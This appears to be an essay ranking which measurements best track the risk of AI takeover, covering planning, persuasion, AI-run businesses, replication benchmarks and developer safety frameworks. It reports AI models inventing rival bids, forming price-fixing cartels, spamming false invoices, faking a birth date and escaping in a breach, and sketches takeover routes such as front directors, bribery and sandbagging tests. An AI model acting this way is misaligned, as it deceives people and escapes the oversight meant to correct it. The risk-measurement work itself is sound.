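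Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested models in a setting closer to real politics. In early 2026 he published the results of 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders. The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. However, no model surrendered, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Threats provoked the opponent more often than they made it back down.

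These results are alarming if anyone plans to let a language model advise a president in a crisis, but they don't show that the models are good at strategy. An AI that needs people to keep its data centres running would be foolish to start a nuclear war. The models may have taken more risks because no lives were at stake, and much stronger models have come out since, so today's systems might do a lot better.

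Duffy and Payne both matched models against other models, so their tests leave out the most important part of the problem, which is that people learn. People compare notes after being cheated, and they can change the rules or call in someone with more authority. A more useful experiment would have the same people play an AI ten times and discuss it between games. If the AI won 60% of the first games but only 20% of the last, its early success would have come mostly from surprise.

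METR expects that hiding from the police or a bank's fraud team would require an AI to do much more complicated work, much more reliably, than METR's software tests do. The commenter who discussed the 40-hour figure also said AI was bad at adversarial settings and settings with many participants. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, so AI systems can get past some human defences. But breaking into a computer is partly a software task, and it is easy to check whether it has worked.

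### Which ability a takeover would need

If a misaligned AI tried to gain power through persuasion and money, it would most need the ability to outmanoeuvre its opponents. Officials, rival companies and security services would change their behaviour as soon as they suspected something, which could make even an excellent plan useless within days. Researchers have also measured this ability less well than the others. The evidence consists of a few games, mostly between models that are now out of date, and it doesn't justify much confidence that AI is either good or bad at strategy.

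An AI would need much less of this ability if nobody opposed it. In the example of the finance ministry that gradually hands its budget to an AI, the AI only has to complete long tasks well enough, for long enough, that officials stop checking them. It doesn't have to trick anyone. Budgets are messier than software and their mistakes take longer to show, so a 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can draft a good budget. But METR's best evidence of rapid progress is on completing long tasks, and every improvement gives the ministry another reason to hand over more of the work.

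## What tests show about earning, holding and spending money

A finance ministry that hands its budget to an AI also pays for the AI's computers. An AI without such a sponsor would need economic agency, which means it would have to earn an income, keep the money where nobody could take it back, spend it on computing power or workers, and survive fraud, competition and legal challenges. AI systems can already spend money and are starting to earn some, but they can't legally own it.

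### A simulated vending machine

The best-known test of earning is *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs, which studies AI systems by giving them businesses to run. In this simulation, an AI starts with $500 and has one year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the AI fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

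Early models were very bad at handling money. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that in the first version of the test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after wrongly concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished the year with an average of $15,515 over five runs.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. The best AI made about a quarter as much. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month, and if it continued at that rate, AI would need nearly five more years to reach the human figure.

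In another business simulation, AI systems started with $1 million and ran a company for 500 days. The best one ended with $12.6 million, but a simple program that followed fixed rules made $15.8 million. So a large profit in a simulation may be partly due to an easy market.

### Shops with real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a modified version of Claude lost money. Employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. By August, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines with total sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), but the report doesn't count that as profit.

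By Andon Labs' account, the best models were running real vending machines at a profit by the end of 2025. That casts doubt on Cotra's statement in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't yet do so. Results depended heavily on the customers. In late 2025, an AI with $1,000 ran a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices, where reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock. Futurism reports that it also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went bust.

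Stronger models have come out since, and a staffed shop would now be a better example than a vending machine of something AI can't run. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude and started with $100,000. By September it had $60,000 left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A reporter who visited on a sunny afternoon found no other customers. When he tried to buy an Olipop soda, Luna told him the shop didn't sell lollipops.

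Luna's record as an employer is mixed. One clerk called it a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but also said he felt as if he were running the shop while an AI held the checklist. Luna fired another worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and needed reminding. This fits Cotra's view that AI systems do badly on long, open-ended projects because they are poor at learning on the job and lack flexible long-term memory.

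Andon Labs also gave an AI a café to run in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered its busy first weeks, but ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 there before a GPT model replaced it. Both the shop and the café were still losing money in September. They have to cover rent and wages, which a vending machine in a friendly office mostly avoids. Many human owners also fail to cover these costs.

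### Starting a business from nothing

A misaligned AI that had escaped from its developer wouldn't have Luna's $100,000. The tests closest to that situation give an AI a little money and tell it to find its own customers.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Most spent more than half the time paused, one of them for more than 40 hours. In an earlier trial, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the company gave one model an existing phone app to run for 24 hours. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new money.

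The models could build products but couldn't get anyone to pay for them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked people's software for problems. When email companies blocked its advertising, it sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company Stripe would email the invoices.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, used newer models and banned unsolicited messages. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business and ran them for 77 hours without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results.

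| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Fable was the only model that had steady sales, mostly of same-day funeral programmes and reports that builders need for permits.

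Fable may be closer to a profit than the table suggests. It turned 1.7% of the clicks on its adverts into sales, while a typical business run by people converts about 4%. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640 and would almost have covered its costs of about $1,710, which exclude its own computing. Fable also had only three days, and most companies started by people would lose money in that time.

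### Freelance work

An AI could also earn money by selling its labour instead of running a shop. The Remote Labor Index tests this with 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advert or drawing a floor plan. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects are worth more than $140,000 in total and took people more than 6,000 hours. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

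*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) reported that the best AI scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the summer of 2026. The score rose sixfold in less than a year, but most of the work still falls short of a professional standard. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the 3D model that was supposed to produce the picture was a crude, untextured lump.

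Whether this would pay depends on the cost of computing. The average project is worth about $583. If Fable 5 took on projects like these at random and clients paid only for work as good as a professional's, it would earn about $92 per attempt:

0.158 × $583 ≈ $92

The researchers let the AI spend up to $150 per attempt, so it could easily lose money. It would do much better if it could tell beforehand which projects suited it. However, when the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human judges, it rated GPT-5.5's success at 17.9%, compared with the human judges' 6.3%. An AI freelancer with equally poor judgement would send out a lot of bad work and lose its clients.

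Time horizons fit software fairly well, but on these projects AI is no more likely to fail when the work takes people longer, so a job's length doesn't help in choosing one. The projects also come with a client and instructions. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession. A real freelancer has to find a client first, and the models in Bottleneck Labs' trial failed to do that.

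### Paying for its own computers

Spending money is easy for AI systems. In these trials they bought advertising and software subscriptions and hired shop assistants, and AI agents also advertise jobs on RentAHuman. Earning enough to cover their own running costs is much harder. Bottleneck Labs' seven models ran up about $2,800 in model fees, nearly eight times what they spent on everything else, and Luna's revenue is far below the cost of running it.

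The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests several of the abilities an AI would need to keep running without its developer. Broadly, these are getting money and computing power, copying its weights out of its developer's storage, starting new copies, and keeping them running. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous abilities, lists a top RepliBench score of 68%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model dates from February 2025, so the score is a poor guide to what today's models can do.

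RepliBench also tests each step separately, and an AI that can do every step might still fail to do them all in a row. When the institute published the test in 2025, the models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably.

In 2024, METR estimated that a population of independent AI systems would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if it took about 5% of the market in one common email scam, in which criminals impersonate a boss or a supplier. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each advanced AI chip, $200 million would rent about 11,000 chips around the clock for a year.

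The estimate is useful because it relies on an existing market, not a hypothetical new industry. But the 5% is an assumption. Human criminals would compete for the same victims, and banks and email companies would use AI to catch the scams. Qwen's invoices earned no money, though this is weak evidence because they were barely disguised.

### Cheats, rivals and complaints

A profitable business attracts people who try to take its money. In 2025, the AI running the kiosk at the Wall Street Journal did badly against determined customers. *Vending-Bench 2* includes dishonest suppliers, and the best models now handle them by haggling or finding another supplier. But those suppliers can't learn a model's weaknesses from one run to the next, as human fraudsters could.

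Some models have competed ruthlessly in simulated businesses. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record while inventing bids from other suppliers, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Models may behave differently when they can tell a business is simulated, so it isn't clear they would try this with real companies.

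If they did, they would probably get caught at least some of the time. Price-fixing is illegal in most rich countries, and rivals can report it. Even spam led Bottleneck Labs to stop two of the models running its businesses and cancel every invoice. People had complained to the company about Qwen's messages, and a job seeker had publicly asked whether anyone else was hearing from Grok's CV-writing service three times a day.

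No experiment has tested whether an AI could withstand a lawsuit or a tax inspection. Bottleneck Labs could stop Qwen without going to court because Qwen never owned the accounts.

### Who owns the money

In all these trials, a person or a company was the legal owner. Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease for Luna's shop and gave Luna a company credit card, which they could cancel at any time.

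The law currently leaves no alternative, because only people and legal persons, such as companies, can own property, and an AI is neither. According to JURIST, if an AI agent hires someone, the contract has to belong to its developer, the company that holds the account, or the website. An AI whose money disappeared couldn't sue to get it back, and if the owner of record decided to keep the money, the courts would side with the owner.

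An AI could lie about its identity. In Andon Labs' December trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a date of birth to get through a sign-up form, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. A bank that asks for a passport is harder to fool. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks, because anyone who knows a wallet's secret key can move the money. But exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars usually check identities, and an electricity company will ask for a customer's name.

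An AI might hide more easily behind a company. In his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that gradually replaces its workers with machines, leaves its decisions to computers, and buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law would prevent this and that outsiders would hardly notice.

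Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human, which is at least one obstacle to an AI running a company today. But a company could pay someone to hold the title and sign whatever the AI produced. That person could in principle take control of the company, so an AI would want a director who was loyal, frightened or not very curious.

### How much money would give leverage over a state

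Whether money gives anyone leverage over a state depends on what the state would lose by refusing and on whether it could seize the money, so no particular sum guarantees that leverage.

In 1992, the investor George Soros bet about $10 billion against the pound and helped force Britain out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system for keeping currencies stable. He changed one policy that was already in trouble, but he couldn't have dictated the government's next budget. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia, with around $15 billion, when the police arrested him in 2003. He spent ten years in prison and lost his oil company. A government could even more easily seize money from an AI that had no legal right to it.

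The $200 million income in METR's estimate is small by this standard, about 0.003% of the roughly $7 trillion the US government spends each year. An AI could still use it to bribe a lot of officials, which would be a cheaper way to influence a government than threatening its finances.

An AI's real leverage would come from being hard to replace. Suppose companies run by AI paid a third of a country's taxes. A government that closed them would have to cut pensions or borrow heavily. It could seize the companies and keep them open only if it had people, or another AI, able to run them.

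### Other people's money

An AI could reach that position much faster by directing people's wealth than by building up its own. An AI that started with $1 million and doubled it every year would need about 17 years to reach $100 billion. A pension fund that already had $100 billion could put an AI in charge of its investments in an afternoon, and the AI would not need false passports or secret companies.

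People already give others this kind of power. The investment firm BlackRock manages more than $10 trillion, nearly all of it other people's money, and votes on behalf of many of its clients at company meetings. Its clients can leave, which limits how it can use that power. An AI manager's clients could leave too, unless every other manager relied on the same AI.

Handing a business over to an AI agent is also becoming easier. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the system behind Luna's shop. Pion lets people give an agent a company's email, phone and bank account. Andon Labs admits that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and wants strong automatic monitoring in place first.

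Dan-Cohen advised judging such arrangements by who actually has control rather than by what is written in the paperwork. By that test, an AI on Pion would control the company's money, without owning any of it, if the owners approved every payment without reading it.

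## Which measurements tell us most about the risk

Slow progress in robotics lowers only the part of the risk that depends on robots. Suppose, with invented and independent probabilities, that the robot route to takeover has a 10% chance of succeeding and the non-physical route has an 8% chance, which makes 17.2% in total. If progress stays slow and the robot route's chance falls to 1%, the total almost halves, to 8.9%. Even proof that capable robots were impossible would then lower the total only to 8%, so anyone who already expects robots to stay clumsy would learn more about the risk by measuring something else.

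### Abilities an AI needs and abilities it can swap

Suppose the 8% comes from two requirements. The AI has to outplan the people who might stop it, which it has a 10% chance of doing, and it has to get helpers by persuading or paying them. It has a 60% chance of persuading enough people and a 50% chance of earning enough to hire them, so the chance that both methods fail is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. That leaves an 80% chance of getting helpers, which makes the chance of takeover 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%.

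A perfect test of one ability would change the 8% as follows.

| Ability tested | If the AI has it | If the AI lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning against opponents | 80% | 0% |
| Persuading enough people | 10% | 5% |
| Earning enough money | 10% | 6% |

The planning test matters far more than the others in this example because persuasion and money can replace each other, but nothing can replace planning. Proving that a model could never earn money would cut the risk by only a quarter. If the AI needed both persuasion and money, failing either test would bring the risk to zero.

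In practice, these abilities are correlated. A brilliant strategist could probably work out how to make money, so a high planning score should also raise our estimates of the other two abilities. An AI that wanted to build robots in secret would also have to outplan its opponents, so we can learn something about both routes from a planning test.

An AI that has been given authority might not need any of the three abilities, as with the AI that runs a ministry's budget. If so, a reassuring result on a planning test would still leave a good deal of risk that the table doesn't show.

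### What researchers track

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous abilities that developers should test for: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes recognising whether someone is testing the model. Self-proliferation includes escaping from the developer, earning money and using it to run more AI systems.

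Robotics is not on the list. The list isn't exhaustive, but the omission fits the paper's point that an AI could sometimes outsource an ability it lacks to people, such as online workers. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several abilities and call for research into which combinations are most dangerous.

The list leaves out "structural" risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with the rest of society, because testing a model reveals little about them. That is reasonable, since no test of a model can show how many ministries have stopped checking its work. But it means the list covers neither how much authority people have delegated to AI nor how many workers AI needs, and nobody seems to measure either regularly.

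In January 2026, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched TakeOverBench, which uses public tests to track most of the abilities on the list. These were four of its entries in early April 2026.

| Ability | Test | Best score | Months without an update | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 | Whether people would do something that costs them |
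| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 | Whether an AI can change events as well as predict them |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | 13 | Whether an AI can do every step in a row while people try to stop it |
| Long-term planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | 4 | Whether a plan survives opponents who adapt |

Each test is a proxy for an ability it does not measure directly. MakeMeSay is probably the weakest of the four. It is a game in which one AI tries to get another to say a secret word without realising what the word is. The target is not human and loses nothing by saying the word, so an AI could excel at the game and still not know how to persuade an engineer to risk prison.

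ForecastBench, which tests predictions about future events, was a natural choice because Shevlane and colleagues suggested forecasting contests as a sign of political skill. The 23% figure is badly out of date, because AI has since roughly matched the best human forecasters.

The 12% for planning means that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4.8 hours, which is 12% of the 40 hours that TakeOverBench counts as 100%. It doesn't mean that AI was 12% of the way to a takeover. Until 29 January, TakeOverBench counted eight hours as 100%, which would have given the same model a score of 60%. METR's newer figure of 27 hours comes to about 68% on the current scale. The number of hours is informative, but the percentage depends on a threshold that nobody has shown to be right.

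TakeOverBench had no test for deception. This is a serious gap, because an AI that could deceive its testers might deliberately score below its true ability on the other tests.

TakeOverBench also describes four takeover scenarios and lists the abilities each requires. In one, *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, the AI combines communication and social engineering with long-term planning. These lists are useful, but they don't show which abilities could replace each other. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how capable an AI would have to be to take over, and that it isn't always clear how to measure the relevant capabilities with benchmarks.

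### What developers and regulators test for

OpenAI and Google disagree about whether persuasion is dangerous enough to need a threshold of its own.

OpenAI originally tracked both persuasion and "model autonomy" as major risks, but it dropped persuasion in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI planned to address persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics singled out this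 change.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm is a poor fit for disempowerment. Under it, a country could permanently lose the ability to govern itself without the loss counting as severe, as long as nobody died and the economy wasn't damaged. Shevlane and colleagues had avoided this problem by including the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments among their examples of extreme harm.

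In the same update, OpenAI split up model autonomy. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked risk but moved two other parts into a research category with weaker requirements. One is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, including tricking people when necessary. The other is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI said its account of how these abilities would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. These abilities are close to what a takeover without robots would require, though OpenAI's description of the research may be fair.

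Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. It recommends less security for such a model than for one that greatly speeds up AI research, because manipulation would cause harm more slowly and society could defend itself.

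Google's wording is better than OpenAI's omission, particularly because it includes behaviour as well as beliefs, and the two didn't reliably change together in the petition experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that measured both, along with how readily a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

But Google is mostly thinking about human misuse of a model. A misaligned AI that tried to win over its own engineers might win them over before the company released it, and an engineer can copy a model's files in an afternoon. Google's argument that the harm would be slow is much stronger for propaganda than for this case. The company has a separate threshold for models that are so stealthy and aware of their situation that it can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

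The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to Google's approach. Developers that sign it agree to assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR includes the same four in a sample safety framework based mainly on the code's third draft. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's mandatory AI Act. The Act's duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and its original timetable let the European Commission start fining developers a year later.

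OpenAI dropped manipulation from one set of rules but covers it in another, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the EU code and a Californian law. The framework sets no levels for manipulation, describes the whole approach as exploratory, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google assesses manipulation in its safety reporting, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on it.

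Monitoring is a sensible way to catch a propaganda campaign, which needs thousands of messages and leaves plenty of evidence. It is less likely to catch an AI that talks one official into giving it a password. The persuasion experiments are fairly reassuring about mass opinion, but they barely test whether an AI could manipulate a few well-placed people, so monitoring would work best against the kind of persuasion that seems less dangerous.

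The most relevant threshold in the governance framework is the highest of its three levels for loss of control. At that level, a model can work alone for long periods, hide what it is doing, and "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is much closer to a real takeover than running a vending machine, because the model must gain resources while opponents try to stop it. However, OpenAI says these levels may change substantially.

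OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but on 1 September it still used the existing version to rate its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary with the same title, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) notes that they refer to a measure called perplexity and complains that their proposal amounts to having no limits.

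Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity could be a decent measure of general progress, but it doesn't show which abilities a model has, so a limit on it might not distinguish between two models that differ mainly in how persuasive post-training has made them.

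### An order of importance

A reliable test for misalignment would be more useful than any test of ability, but a system that plans to misbehave later has good reason to behave well while people are watching. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. On that cautious assumption, the most useful things to measure are probably, in order, how much authority people have delegated to AI, how well it plans against opponents, how well it persuades people to make sacrifices, how many human workers it needs, and how much income it can earn on its own.

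Delegated authority comes first because it can make up for weaknesses in everything else and because it matters even if no AI is plotting. An AI would also find it harder to hide its authority than its ability by doing badly on a test. A record of what each system has permission to do is useful even when developers underestimate what the system can do. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

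How often officials overrule an AI would be a poor measure by itself, since they might rarely overrule it because it is right or because they have stopped reading its work. Planting mistakes would help auditors distinguish between these explanations. Suppose auditors secretly put 100 serious errors a year into an AI's draft budgets, and remove any that officials miss before those errors cause harm. If officials catch 90 in the first year and 20 in the fifth, they have given up most of their control, even though a minister still signs every budget. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

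Auditors could also record whether the ministry can manage for a week without the system and how many other ministries use the same model. They should pay most attention to authority over police, public money, appointments, and the rules for supervising AI. Pilots delegate a lot of flying to autopilots without threatening democracy, but an AI that decides which complaints about AI reach a regulator could be much more dangerous, even if it handles only a few hundred complaints a year.

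Neither OpenAI nor Google has a threshold for this kind of authority. Google comes closest by considering the scale of a deployment, reasoning that a small private release may pose less risk than a large public one. But an AI that helps a billion children with homework could have less authority than one that advises a single central bank.

Planning against opponents comes second because an AI could hardly seize power deliberately without it. It is also the ability we have the least evidence about, so a good test would be especially valuable. METR's time horizons are still worth tracking, but more as a sign of how much work people will soon delegate to AI than as a measure of political skill.

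Persuasion ranks slightly lower because an AI could sometimes use money or authority instead. It still ranks above income because an AI might need help from a particular engineer who wouldn't take a bribe. The useful measurement is how often an AI can persuade people to give up something important, such as their job or their right to overrule the AI, and to stick to that decision for months.

The number of workers AI depends on indicates how much leverage humans have left only if we also know how many people could replace those workers. Statisticians should therefore count both for each essential industry. One count a year would probably be enough, since mines and power stations don't replace their staff quickly.

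Independent income ranks last because an AI can do a lot with other people's money and a government can seize whatever the AI earns. Researchers also measure it better than most of the other candidates. It would rank higher if AI systems began paying for their own computers with income from real businesses and kept doing so after someone tried to shut them down, which would suggest that an escaped AI could survive.

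### The case for a different order

There is a good case for ranking measurements of planning ability first. Delegation is dangerous mainly if people can't take the authority back, and they usually can if the AI isn't clever enough to stop them. A government that found its budget AI behaving strangely could switch it off, hire accountants to replace it and recover after a difficult year. On this view, delegation gives an AI an opportunity, but the AI must be good at planning to turn it into lasting control.

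Tests of planning also give earlier warning than audits of delegation, because developers can test a model before they release it, while auditors can measure delegation only after it has happened. If AI became capable of seizing power within a few months, a yearly audit of ministries would be too slow. Anyone who expects a sudden takeover by a misaligned AI should probably rank planning first.

The argument for testing planning is weaker if people lose control gradually. A government might leave an AI in charge because switching it off would delay pension payments, even if the AI had never outwitted anyone. A planning test would give no warning of that. Nobody has a good planning test yet either, whereas auditors could start planting errors in budgets next month to see whether anyone catches them. These considerations slightly favour measuring delegation, but a convincing test of planning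 against experienced human opponents could reverse the order.

Jack Clark might rank the number of workers first, since he thinks a true takeover requires people to be redundant. That ranking makes sense for someone worried mainly about extermination, because an AI that still depends on people has good reason not to kill them all.

### Where robot measurements still belong

Robots matter most for extermination and for how long people keep their leverage, so robot measurements should feed into the count of workers. The useful figure is how many essential jobs robots can do from start to finish, including repairing each other. We learn something about this from a robot that packs car parts for a week without help, but very little from one that dances on a stage.

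Robots that can use force should be counted separately, because they could replace soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A few thousand armed robots guarding a capital could weaken people's position more than a million robots stacking shelves, even though they would barely change the number of human workers AI needs.

Laboratory automation deserves attention for a similar reason. One of OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds for biological risk depends on physical equipment, although OpenAI has no general threshold for robotics. A model reaches the biological threshold if somebody can connect it to tools that make a dangerous biological agent from beginning to end without human intervention. Such equipment wouldn't need legs or a human-like hand, so slow progress in humanoid robots would be weak evidence of how soon a model might cross this threshold.
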